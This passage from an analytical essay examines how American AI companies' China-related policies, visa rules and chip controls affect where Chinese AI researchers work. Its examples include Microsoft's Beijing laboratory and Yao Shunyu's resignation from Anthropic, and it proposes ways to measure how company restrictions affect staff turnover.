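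On one reading, Microsoft trained its own competitors. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers* makes a broader version of this argument and warns that China may now overtake the United States in AI innovation. At ICLR, another leading conference, American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021, but the numbers were almost equal by 2025. However, this change came more than two decades after the laboratory opened, and Chinese universities trained far more people than Microsoft did.

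The opposite view is that the United States has gained more from these exchanges than it has lost. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, Simon (2026) credits the country with an exceptional "capture effect" in attracting high-performing Chinese researchers. The makeup of AI companies' staff is good evidence of this. Metz and Tan reported that seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it launched its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were born in China. The Economist found that 15% of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree, although the list included marketing and design staff.

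Simon's argument fits people who move to the United States better than people who work for an American company in Beijing. If a Chinese graduate of Carnegie Mellon joins Google in California, American employers are likely to keep most of the benefit of that person's later work. But an engineer who leaves Microsoft in Beijing probably goes to a Chinese employer. Microsoft has still had several years of the engineer's work, and the published results are available to everyone, but the company benefits much less from what the engineer does next.

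Nobody can say what the laboratory's alumni would have done if it had not existed. Some might have gone to American universities and stayed. Others would probably have joined Chinese companies sooner, with less training, and Microsoft would have had no part in developing residual networks.

### Yao Shunyu's departure from Anthropic

Company policy on China can also lead employees outside China to resign. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resigned from Anthropic in San Francisco in September 2025 after less than a year. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) distinguishes him from the Yao Shunyu who works for Tencent.

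In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of his decision to leave Anthropic to the company's "anti-china statements". He objected especially to a recent announcement that, he wrote, had called China an "adversarial nation", though he believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with the statement. Anthropic had extended its ban on Chinese-controlled customers earlier that month. He called the other 60% "more complicated" and said he could not explain most of it because it involved internal information.

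Yao joined Google DeepMind ten days after resigning, so Anthropic lost him to another American company. He objected to how Anthropic described China and did not complain of any limit on his own access. Employers still have some reason to consider the wording of a restriction as well as its scope, since Chinese employees it does not cover will also read it.

He also wrote in his post that people in core AI research no longer write papers. If so, the studies of NeurIPS authors will tend to miss the researchers whom the leading companies most want to keep.

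### Separating company rules from other causes

No study has isolated the effect of a company's own restrictions on staff in China. These restrictions coincided with many other reasons to leave an American employer or avoid moving to America.

Visa rules affect where researchers choose to work. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a four-year limit on student stays, which is too short for most doctorates. In a survey that Kraus cites, 18% of foreign students who planned to finish a doctorate and remain in the United States said they would "definitely" not have come under such a rule, and another 31% said they probably would not have. Pay and opportunities in China have also improved. The Economist describes one Chinese recruitment scheme that offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Researchers who had recently returned to China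 told the newspaper that jobs, interesting work and family outweighed the long hours. Staying in China is not always a choice, however, because some leading specialists have needed official approval to travel since 2026.

Chip controls are especially hard to separate from company policy. If Microsoft denies an engineer in Shanghai access to a new processor, the engineer may resent the company even though US law may have required the denial.

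A company could use its personnel records to measure how a restriction affects turnover, though none has published such figures. Suppose annual turnover rises from 9% to 15% in a Shanghai team that loses access to a system, and from 9% to 12% in a similar team that keeps its access. Better pay at Chinese companies should affect both teams, so the extra three percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of the restriction's effect. The comparison would fail if the first team's skills had also become more valuable to competitors, which is quite likely because companies restrict the most valuable work first.

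Outside researchers could use public data to test the effect of one restriction. Brad Smith told senators in 2023 that Microsoft's laboratory did not work with academics at universities on the US Entity List. That list includes Beihang University in Beijing, and Yamauchi and Katsurai's data include 124 papers that Beihang wrote jointly with companies. If researchers established when Microsoft's rule began, they could check whether the number of papers Microsoft wrote with Beihang fell while the number Alibaba wrote with Beihang did not. This would show how the rule affected joint research, but not whether any researcher left Microsoft because of it.
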